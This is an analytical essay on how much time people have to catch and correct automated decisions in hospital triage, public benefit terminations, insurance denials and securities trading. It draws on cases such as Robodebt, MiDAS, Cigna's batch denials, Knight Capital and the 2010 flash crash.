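### Automatic escalation with power to downgrade

If a clinician has too little time to check a recommendation, the hospital can let the software raise a patient's urgency at once and let a clinician lower it later. The increase doesn't need a clinician's approval, so a patient whom nobody has time to check stays near the front of the queue.

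A hospital can send a stroke team away after a false alarm, but it cannot restore brain tissue that died while the team waited for confirmation. This justifies automatic steps such as alerting the team or reserving a room, but not giving a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding. It also doesn't justify letting software lower a patient's urgency rating by itself, because a clinician who responds to a false alarm can discover the mistake, while a patient wrongly moved down the queue may see nobody until it is too late.

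The main objection is that too many alarms make all of them useless. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert, detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would therefore miss 67 and raise about 240 false alarms.

False alarms also delay care for the patients the system is meant to help. Suppose software moves eight patients into category 2 together, and only one belongs there, about the same proportion as in the Epic test. If one doctor sees them in random order and spends ten minutes with each, the urgent patient will wait 35 minutes on average, which exceeds the ten-minute limit. If half the alerts were right, as with the stroke software, and two patients were moved together, the urgent one would wait five minutes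 on average.

Letting nurses downgrade patients can make up for the less accurate system's false alarms. If a nurse spends two minutes on each of the eight patients and correctly downgrades the seven false alarms, the urgent one reaches the doctor after nine minutes on average. But the nurse must make no mistakes, and someone who has just dismissed seven alerts in a row may be quick to dismiss the eighth. Nurses who rely on the software may also get worse at spotting urgent patients themselves, as the Polish endoscopists may have become worse at spotting polyps.

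Automatic escalation therefore suits stroke better than sepsis at present. For stroke, a scan gives a fairly clear answer, the same specialists respond each time, and about half the alerts in one hospital were right. For sepsis, a hospital could let the software send a nurse to the bedside automatically but leave antibiotics to a doctor. The hospital would need to follow up the patients whom nurses downgrade, as well as those they treat, to find urgent cases dismissed by mistake.

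## Public benefits: weeks to appeal and harm while waiting

A benefits agency can usually give people much more time than a hospital or a control room. Nearly all the deadlines in its procedures are a matter of choice, and they run to weeks. But claimants also face deadlines the agency does not set, such as the day their rent is due or their medicine runs out. A claimant can therefore appeal on time and win but still get the decision too late.

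### From notice to decision

When an agency stops a benefit, the case normally has five stages. The agency sends a *notice* explaining what it will do and why. Payments stop on the *effective date*. The claimant files a *request for review*, which leads to a *hearing* or a second look at the file. An official or judge then makes a *decision*.

Claimants who can keep their payments going by filing the request before the termination takes effect have a temporary veto over it. Otherwise, they can only have the decision reviewed later. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, offers the veto, while British and Dutch claimants mostly get later review.

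| | US Medicaid | UK benefits | Dutch administrative decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before payments stop | Normally 10 days | No general minimum | No general minimum |
| Time to ask for review | Up to 90 days | Usually one month, then another month to appeal to a tribunal | Six weeks |
| Time for the decision | Ordinarily 90 days | No fixed limit | Six weeks, or 12 with an advisory committee |
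| Payment during the review | Continues if the claimant asks before the effective date | Usually does not continue | Does not continue unless a court orders it |

The Medicaid deadlines come from *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A state may allow less than the 90-day maximum for requesting a hearing. The agency can shorten the warning to five days if it has evidence of probable fraud.

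In Britain, claimants usually have to ask the department that made a benefit decision to reconsider it before they can appeal to a tribunal. The government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, gives them one month to ask, or longer with a good reason such as a stay in hospital. Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision* warns that the department will look at the whole claim again and may reduce or end it. The tribunal usually accepts late appeals up to 13 months after the decision, according to Citizens Advice's *Appealing against a benefit decision*. If the department suspends payments while it checks whether a claimant is eligible, the claimant cannot appeal against the suspension.

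Dutch law is stricter. An objection filed after six weeks is in principle inadmissible, according to a government answer to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The agency's deadline to respond starts only when those six weeks end, under rules published in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2009). Someone who objects on the first day may therefore wait 12 weeks for an answer, or 18 if there is an advisory committee. *De korte bezwaartermijn belemmert de toegang tot de rechter*, an article in a Dutch law journal, argues that the six-week limit obstructs access to the courts, since people usually have years to bring other kinds of claim.

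### Ninety days to appeal, about ten to keep coverage

Suppose an American woman with diabetes gets her insulin through Medicaid. Software matches her to someone else's wages, and the agency concludes that she earns too much. Her state gives the minimum notice and the maximum 90 days to appeal.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The agency posts a notice that her coverage will end on 12 February |
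| 8 February | The letter arrives |
| 11 February | Last day to request a hearing and be sure of keeping coverage |
| 12 February | Coverage ends |
| 22 February | Last day to request a hearing and have the agency consider restoring coverage in the meantime |
| 3 May | Last day to request a hearing |
| 1 August | Ordinary deadline for a decision if she asked on 3 May |

She has 90 days to appeal, but she can be sure of keeping her coverage only if she appeals within nine, and mail delivery takes up six of those days. If she appeals on 11 February, her coverage continues until the decision, which is due by 12 May. Waiting one more day could leave her uninsured for those three months.

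Suppose she has two weeks of insulin left when her coverage ends and cannot afford more. To prevent harm, her coverage must then be restored by 26 February, more than two months before the legal deadline. If she wins, eCFR's *Procedures* requires the agency to make corrective payments back to the date of its mistake. These can cover bills she has run up, but they cannot reverse damage from going without insulin. She can ask for a faster hearing if the ordinary wait could endanger her health, but she has to know she can.

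Keeping the coverage is also risky, because if she loses, the agency may recover the cost of the care she received while waiting. An eligible claimant who does not understand the notice may reasonably decide not to take that risk.

### Goldberg v. Kelly

The right to keep payments going until a hearing comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before stopping their payments and let them object in writing, but it offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled five to three that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process.

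Justice William Brennan's argument for the majority was largely about time. Welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so cutting it off can leave an eligible person with nothing to live on while they wait for the dispute to be resolved. They must then spend their days finding money for essentials, which leaves less time to fight the decision. The Court therefore required a hearing before payments stopped, at which recipients could speak in person, question witnesses and get a decision from someone impartial.

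Justice Hugo Black objected that the state would have to keep paying people who were not entitled to the money and would probably never repay it. He also expected officials to respond by investigating new applicants for longer before approving them, so some needy people would wait longer for a first payment. That delay would do real harm, though an agency can reduce both problems by holding hearings quickly. Federal rules still require Medicaid hearings to meet the standards in *Goldberg*.

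### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later, the Court declined to extend the same protection to disability insurance. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it told judges to weigh three factors when deciding how much process someone is due:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help.
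3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The majority thought the hardship would typically be smaller than in *Goldberg*, because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. It also thought that the medical reports behind such decisions were fairly reliable and that hearings before every termination would be expensive. It therefore allowed benefits to be stopped before a hearing, even though a claimant who eventually won might have waited more than a year. In dissent, Brennan noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

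If software compares wage records with benefit claims and stops payments without anyone opening the file, the argument in *Goldberg* still applies. A family without money for food is equally hungry whether a caseworker or a program made the mistake. But the right to question witnesses does not help much when the evidence comes from a database. The claimant needs to see which records the program used and how it used them. Medicaid claimants can inspect their file and the documents the agency will use at the hearing, though these may not explain the program's formula.

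Under *Mathews*, an agency could argue that payroll data are as routine and objective as a doctor's report. This argument is good if the data are accurate, belong to the right person and go through a correct formula. If the formula is wrong, the program repeats the error in every similar case. Automation can also raise or lower the administrative burden on the government, which is part of the third factor. A program that stops thousands of payments overnight may create thousands of hearings, but it also saves staff time that the agency could use to phone people before stopping their payments.

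For benefits that people need to live on, the three factors seem to favour at least that phone call, because it is cheap and would catch many mismatched records. Whether they favour a full hearing for everyone depends on how often the software is wrong, and agencies often do not know this when they start using it.

The Medicaid rules also allow an agency to stop coverage before the appeal is decided if the hearing establishes that the only dispute is about law or policy. A claimant who accepts the agency's figures but disputes its formula may therefore have less protection than one whose file contains the wrong wages.

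### Three systems that made mass errors

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud. When a claimant's records seemed inconsistent, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

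A state review later found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part, or about 44,000 cases in all. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of case. Either way, staff involvement was not an adequate safeguard, because 44% of those findings were still wrong.

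Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. It divided people's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The scheme would treat him as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden A$13,000. People in his position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

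According to Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. There is no comparable error rate, because a debt based only on averaging was unlawful even if the person had been overpaid.

More recent errors affected Medicaid after states resumed removing people from the programme in April 2023, following a pause during the pandemic. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* attributes hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals to programming errors, flawed data and poor oversight. In one widespread error, software checked whether a whole household qualified for automatic renewal instead of checking each member. Children whose income limit was higher than their parents' could lose coverage because a parent had not returned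 a form.

| | Michigan | Robodebt | Medicaid renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | About 433,000 people | Nearly 500,000 people |
| Time until the practice stopped | Almost 2 years | More than 4 years | About 5 months until federal officials intervened |
| Correction | Review and refunds by 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 | Refunds from 2020, further compensation agreed in 2025 | States restored coverage from September 2023 |

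### Why appeals did not stop the errors sooner

People could appeal in all three systems, but only if they noticed the decision and objected. Many people in Michigan learned of the fraud finding when the state took their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. In Australia, people who could not find old payslips often paid the claimed debt. Some probably assumed a government computer had better records than they did.

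Even a successful appeal usually corrects one case and leaves the rule in place. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Australian appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at his level. The department did not challenge such rulings in a higher forum, where a loss would have been public, and it kept averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme criticised this practice in 2023. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government abandoned debts based only on averaging when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

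An invented example shows how little individual appeals can do against a fast system. Suppose software wrongly terminates benefits for 1,000 people a week, 10% of them appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals will correct 80 of each week's errors and leave 920. If each appeal takes 13 weeks, the software will have wrongly terminated benefits for 13,000 people before the first ruling.

Class actions can challenge the rule itself, but they are slow too. The Petrie-Flom Center describes one that plaintiffs filed in 2020 over Tennessee's computerised eligibility system and won in 2024. The Medicaid renewal error ended sooner because federal officials looked for it in every state at once, which no individual claimant could have done.

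### Few people appeal, and most of those who do succeed

The best recent figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

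Doctors and patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than 80.7%. KFF also notes that some original requests may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In those cases, the insurer's first decision may have been correct given the information it had.

If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, at least 9.3% of all denials were wrong. The error rate could be as high as 97.8%, because 88.5% of denials were never appealed.

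| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80.7% | 81% |

The same confusion has arisen in court. Patients suing UnitedHealth over software that allegedly denied care after hospital stays say it has a 90% error rate. The Petrie-Flom Center explains that this means nine in ten *appealed* denials were reversed. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews*, where the parties gave reversal rates ranging from 58.6% of appealed decisions to 3.3% of all decisions, which could both be true of the same set of cases.

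A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers denied 12% of them. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care and that the unappealed denials were a concern. A patient who needs rehabilitation after surgery may win an appeal only after the weeks in which the care would have helped most.

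Newer figures are lower but cover a different set of insurers. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025, compared with 47% for private Medicaid plans. One possible reason is that an independent body automatically reviews any Medicare Advantage denial that the insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to consider the appeal carefully. If so, a low reversal rate can reflect less careful review of appeals rather than better original decisions.

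To find the true error rate, an agency or insurer would need qualified people to decide a random sample of denials again, including denials that nobody appealed. Michigan's review came close to this, but it took place after people had already been harmed.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the test or treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna would pay for, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. According to a company document, Cigna reportedly expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

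Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

That reply is relevant to how much harm the denials did, since denying a claim after a test can leave the patient with a bill but can't prevent the test. It does not show that the doctors judged the claims. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors' approval was nominal. A company could defend automatic denials for simple mismatches, but it should then call them automatic and test their accuracy instead of relying on a doctor's signature.

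### Medicaid work requirements in 2027

American states are about to automate a much larger set of eligibility checks. Under a 2025 law, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they do 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or similar activity, or attend school at least half-time. Earning $580 a month also counts, according to *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. Parents of children under 14, people who are medically frail and several other groups are exempt.

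The full rule, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), gives people already on Medicaid more time than an ordinary termination does:

1. The state checks the data it can get, such as payroll records and medical claims, before asking the person for anything.
2. If it cannot confirm that the person complies or is exempt, it sends a notice. The person has 30 days from receiving it to respond, and coverage continues in the meantime.
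3. If the response does not settle the matter, the state checks whether the person qualifies for Medicaid in another way. It can then end the coverage with at least 10 days' notice and the right to a hearing.

New applicants get the same 30 days but have no coverage while they wait. Some existing members may not get the 30 days. Under one of two procedures that states can choose, a member who also needs to confirm another fact, such as where they live, can lose coverage without the separate notice if they don't return the renewal form.

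Automatic checks can help people by sparing them paperwork. The Harvard researcher Adrianna McIntyre argues in Marketplace's *Medicaid work requirements are coming* (2026) that people are most likely to stay insured if they have to do very little. When Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, 18,000 people lost coverage. Research found that most were still eligible but had not heard about the change or had trouble with the paperwork.

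States differ in how far they plan to automate. Eighteen told KFF that they would use new data sources, for example to confirm school attendance, while half had not decided. KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that six states plan to use AI for tasks such as processing documents or comparing records. In three states, people on Medicaid will interact directly with AI to get help uploading proof.

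The data will be least useful for some of the people the exemptions are meant to protect. CMS acknowledges that records are unlikely to show who is caring for a relative, and that a new illness may not yet appear in medical claims. So although a match in the data is good evidence that someone qualifies, a missing match is only weak evidence that they don't. States could therefore safely let software renew coverage on its own, but require a person to contact the recipient before ending it. A similar triage rule lets software raise a patient's urgency but not lower it.

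Early results from Nebraska show why that contact matters. The state began enforcing the requirement in May 2026. Of the people subject to it who were due for renewal in July and August, more than nine in ten qualified, and the state confirmed most of them from its own data. But the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that the state refused to renew coverage for 533 people. It had found that only 43 of them did not meet the requirement. The other 490 had not sent information, and nobody knows how many of them were eligible.

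The Medicaid work requirement is due to start in January 2027, but states can put off denials and removals until July if they accept the delay by 11 December. By late November, about a dozen had said they would, and Iowa had declined. States must still check compliance during the delay, which the federal government presents as a chance to test their systems, according to *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026). A state could use those months to call a random sample of the people its software would have removed and estimate the error rate before anyone lost coverage. Neither Michigan nor Australia checked its error rate in advance.

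### Rights to human intervention in Europe and Britain

European law gives people a right that Americans on Medicaid do not have in the same form. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly serious effects if they are based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A benefits agency is most likely to use the third, which requires the authorising law to contain its own suitable safeguards.

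In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Britain has relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows organisations to make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement in it, so a signature after 1.2 seconds should not exempt an organisation from these duties.

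Neither right ensures that a human intervenes in time. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex. Article 22 does not require it to keep paying a benefit in the meantime. The American woman with diabetes would probably be better off with Medicaid's nine days than with a right to human intervention that took a month, because if she makes a request within those nine days, she keeps getting insulin until somebody has heard her case.

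## Financial transactions: cancelling orders and unwinding settled trades

Someone who buys shares by mistake may lose the chance to cancel the order within a thousandth of a second, even though the shares and the money take another day or two to change hands. The buyer can still correct the mistake after that chance has passed, but most ways of doing so cost money or need somebody else's help. A benefits claimant, by comparison, usually has weeks to contest a decision.

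### One trade from order to settlement

Suppose an American fund's software is meant to buy 1,000 shares at $20 but orders 10,000. The order goes to a broker, whose systems check it and pass it to an exchange. The exchange *executes* the order by matching it with other investors' offers to sell, and from that moment the fund has a binding contract to buy.

The next step is *clearing*, in which an organisation called a central counterparty becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller. It adds up what each member owes and is owed, so that each pays or receives only the difference. At *settlement*, the shares move to the buyer and the money to the seller.

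| Stage | Typical length | Who can still act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Under a millisecond to a whole day | The fund or its broker can cancel the order, and the exchange can block the broker |
| Execution | An instant | Nobody can stop it, but the exchange can sometimes cancel the trade afterwards |
| Clearing | Until the next business day | The fund can make an opposite trade |
| Settlement | An instant | Nobody can revoke the transfer once the system's cut-off has passed |
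| Afterwards | Often months or years | A court can order the recipient to pay the money back |

The wait for settlement gives staff time to find the money, send instructions and fix errors such as a wrong account number, but the fund can't use that time to back out of the trade.

American share trades have settled in one business day since May 2024. The European Union still allows two, but *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) shortens the limit to one from 11 October 2027. Firms have to set money aside in case the other side fails before a trade settles. The EU also wants to end the cost of settling later than markets that have already moved to one day.

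Staff will therefore have less time to fix errors. Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2025), Hungary's central bank, reports that the EU's markets regulator has proposed requiring firms to send settlement instructions on the day of the trade and confirm trades in a machine-readable format.

### Why a settled transfer stays settled

*Settlement finality* is the legal rule that nobody can revoke a completed transfer of money or securities. In the EU it rests on *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998), which requires every settlement system to define a moment after which neither its members nor anyone else can revoke a transfer order. That moment may come before the money or securities move.

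This protects banks that are due to receive money, as an invented example shows. Bank A owes Bank B €100 million, B owes Bank C €90 million, and C owes A €80 million. After netting, A pays €20 million, and B and C receive €10 million each. If A could later revoke its payment to B, B would owe €90 million instead of receiving €10 million. B may already have spent the money, and if it could not pay, C would be short of money too.

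The directive therefore forbids unwinding the netting, even if A has since gone bankrupt. According to a review on EU Monitor, the directive sets aside some national insolvency rules for this purpose. Mangatchev (2025) describes the aim as preventing one institution's failure from bringing down others, and notes that the directive now also covers payment and e-money institutions.

Even after a transfer is final, someone who lost money through fraud or a technical error can still sue to recover it, as long as the claim does not revoke the original transfer or unwind the netting. If the claim succeeds, the recipient returns the money in a new payment, provided they still have it.

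### Four remedies for a mistaken trade

The fund that bought too many shares could have cancelled its order at any time before execution. But an order to buy at the current price usually executes at once, so it was probably too late to cancel by the time anyone saw the order. An order to buy only if the price falls to $19 might wait all day, giving someone a realistic chance to notice the extra zero.

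After a trade is executed, the exchange may cancel it if it is *clearly erroneous*. The exchange decides this mainly by price, not quantity. The fund bought ten times as many shares as it should have, but it paid the market price, so the exchange would not cancel the purchase.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, applies similar rules to trades made away from the exchanges. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a trade outside normal hours in a share worth up to $25 generally has to be at least 20% away from the last price to count as clearly erroneous. Officials normally act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. An older exchange rule, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave firms 30 minutes from execution to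 ask for a review.

During normal hours, officials can no longer review most trades. The SEC approved this restriction for one exchange in September 2022, and FINRA (2022) adopted it a month later. Exchanges now block trades at prices outside a set band, so fewer absurd prices need correcting, and people who trade inside the band can rely on their trades. Officials can still review some trades, including those made when the bands were unavailable or after a halt had begun. FINRA's *11891. General* also excludes from review trades made through hacked accounts, which it treats as fraud.

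Faster settlement can also shorten the time to cancel trades. When wrong information about a security distorts its price for several days, FINRA can cancel the whole series of trades except those that have reached their settlement date. Suppose the error lasts from Monday to Wednesday and officials discover it on Wednesday evening. They could cancel Tuesday's and Wednesday's trades under two-day settlement, but only Wednesday's under one-day settlement.

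The fund's best remedy is to make the opposite trade and sell its 9,000 excess shares, because it needs nobody's permission to do that. If the price has fallen to $19.40 by the time someone notices, the fund loses $5,400. Such a large sale may also push the price down. If the fund gets $19.30 on average, it loses $6,300. If the price had risen instead, the fund would have made a profit by luck.

Suing is the slowest remedy. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It sent them nearly $900 million of its own money instead, although three people had approved the transfer. Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million, which Revlon owed them anyway. A judge sided with those lenders in 2021. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, two years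 after the transfer.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not tested whether Power Peg still worked.

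From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before it could do damage. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived, so in practice the time for intervening began only when trading did.

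The eighth server then started working on 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders after it had filled them. Senior staff soon saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

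Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Disconnecting the system would have required much less understanding of the fault than repairing it, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. Popper (2012) calculated a similar rate from Knight's first estimate of its loss.

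That average is only a rough measure of what each minute's delay cost, because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Those positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Only an automatic control could have enforced the limit, but a person who disconnected the system after five minutes would probably have prevented most of the loss.

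*Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only at prices 30% or more away from the opening price. Mondo Visione lists the cut-off price for each of the six. In the stock CO, for example, the exchange cancelled trades at $3.22 or above, so a trade at $3.21 stood.

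Knight had to offset the rest with opposite trades. It announced the next day that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million, according to a statement quoted in Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*.

This was harsh on Knight, but cancelling every trade would have moved much of the loss to people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom had bought shares from Knight and then resold them. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as arguing that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty. The rules did not protect everyone, because Knight's trading moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks and some investors who traded that morning got worse prices as a result.

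### Five seconds in May 2010

The SEC had tightened those rules after the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the official timeline and analyses who was trading. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, when traders were already nervous, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index.

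The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it would sell faster whenever others traded more, even if they were only passing the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, the price had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the official report, quoted by Drum (2010), selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared during the pause. The price stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

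Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is collapsing. The pause probably helped by stopping fast traders from competing to sell first and by giving buy orders time to accumulate. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by an auction that reopens the market in an orderly way. But the 2010 evidence comes from a single event, and nobody knows how the price would have moved without the pause.

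The pause also covered only one product, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent before recovering.

Exchanges announced late in the day that they would cancel the most extreme trades, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010) reports. The cut-off was a 60% change in price, so if a share had stood at $40, the exchanges would cancel a sale at $15 but not one at $17. Investors had to wait hours to learn which of their trades would stand, and some had probably made further trades in the meantime.

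### Limits, kill switches and price bands

Since then, regulators have relied more on preventing bad trades than on cancelling them.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | Time it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, badly priced or apparently a duplicate | Blocks the order before it reaches the exchange |
| Kill switch | A person's command or an automatic trigger | Cancels all unexecuted orders at once |
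| Price band | The best offer to buy or sell a share reaches the edge of its band | 15 seconds, then a five-minute pause if the market has not corrected itself |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | The rest of the day |

The SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to set pre-trade limits, was already in force in 2012, when Knight violated it. A control comparing the orders entering the faulty system with those leaving it would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out. A pre-trade limit low enough to catch every mistake would also block some large orders that customers want.

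A kill switch still helps when a limit fails. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have one that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. But a kill switch can't undo trades that have already happened. If Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then.

Price bands apply to individual shares. For large companies, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, which runs the system, counts 97,195 times in 2025 that a price reached the edge of its band. Of these, 10,763 led to a five-minute pause. The rest ended on their own within 15 seconds, usually too soon for a person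 to have investigated the cause.

Because the band follows the average, a share that falls slowly can lose far more than 5% without triggering a pause. The bands also apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. In May 2026 the committee was preparing a proposal for overnight bands because exchanges planned to start overnight trading that December. The bands will matter more overnight, when few people are at their desks.

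A person can read the news about one company in five minutes, but not about hundreds. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,529 halts, according to an exchange executive quoted in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016). That is about four a minute over a normal trading day.

### Halts that speed up selling

Market-wide trading halts are meant for people as much as machines. In IFLR's *PRIMER*, the lawyer Colin Lloyd explains that they let the market "absorb and digest events". A 15-minute halt gives investors time to find out why prices are falling, brokers time to check that their software is working, and buyers time to find money.

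The objection to trading halts is that investors who expect one may sell sooner, for fear of being unable to sell later, and so help trigger it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, use a mathematical model to show how a halt can lower prices and make them more volatile as they near the threshold.

The best-known example is China's new rules of January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of the opening. When trading resumed, the decline reached 7% almost immediately, and the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the rules that evening.

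The Chinese market might have fallen that day anyway, so the speed of the fall doesn't prove that the rules caused it. But the thresholds were badly placed, because once trading resumed after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had to do so before the market fell another two percentage points and closed for the day.

American thresholds are further apart, and Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that the 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. According to Fidelity, the market halted four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found no significant magnet effect. Its members were not neutral, since they had helped design the system, but their conclusion is consistent with the market not reaching the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

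A halt can therefore improve decisions if the next threshold is far enough away that investors have no reason to rush, but it cannot guarantee a good price, even to those who spend the 15 minutes thinking carefully. Fidelity warns that a share may reopen far above or below its last price.

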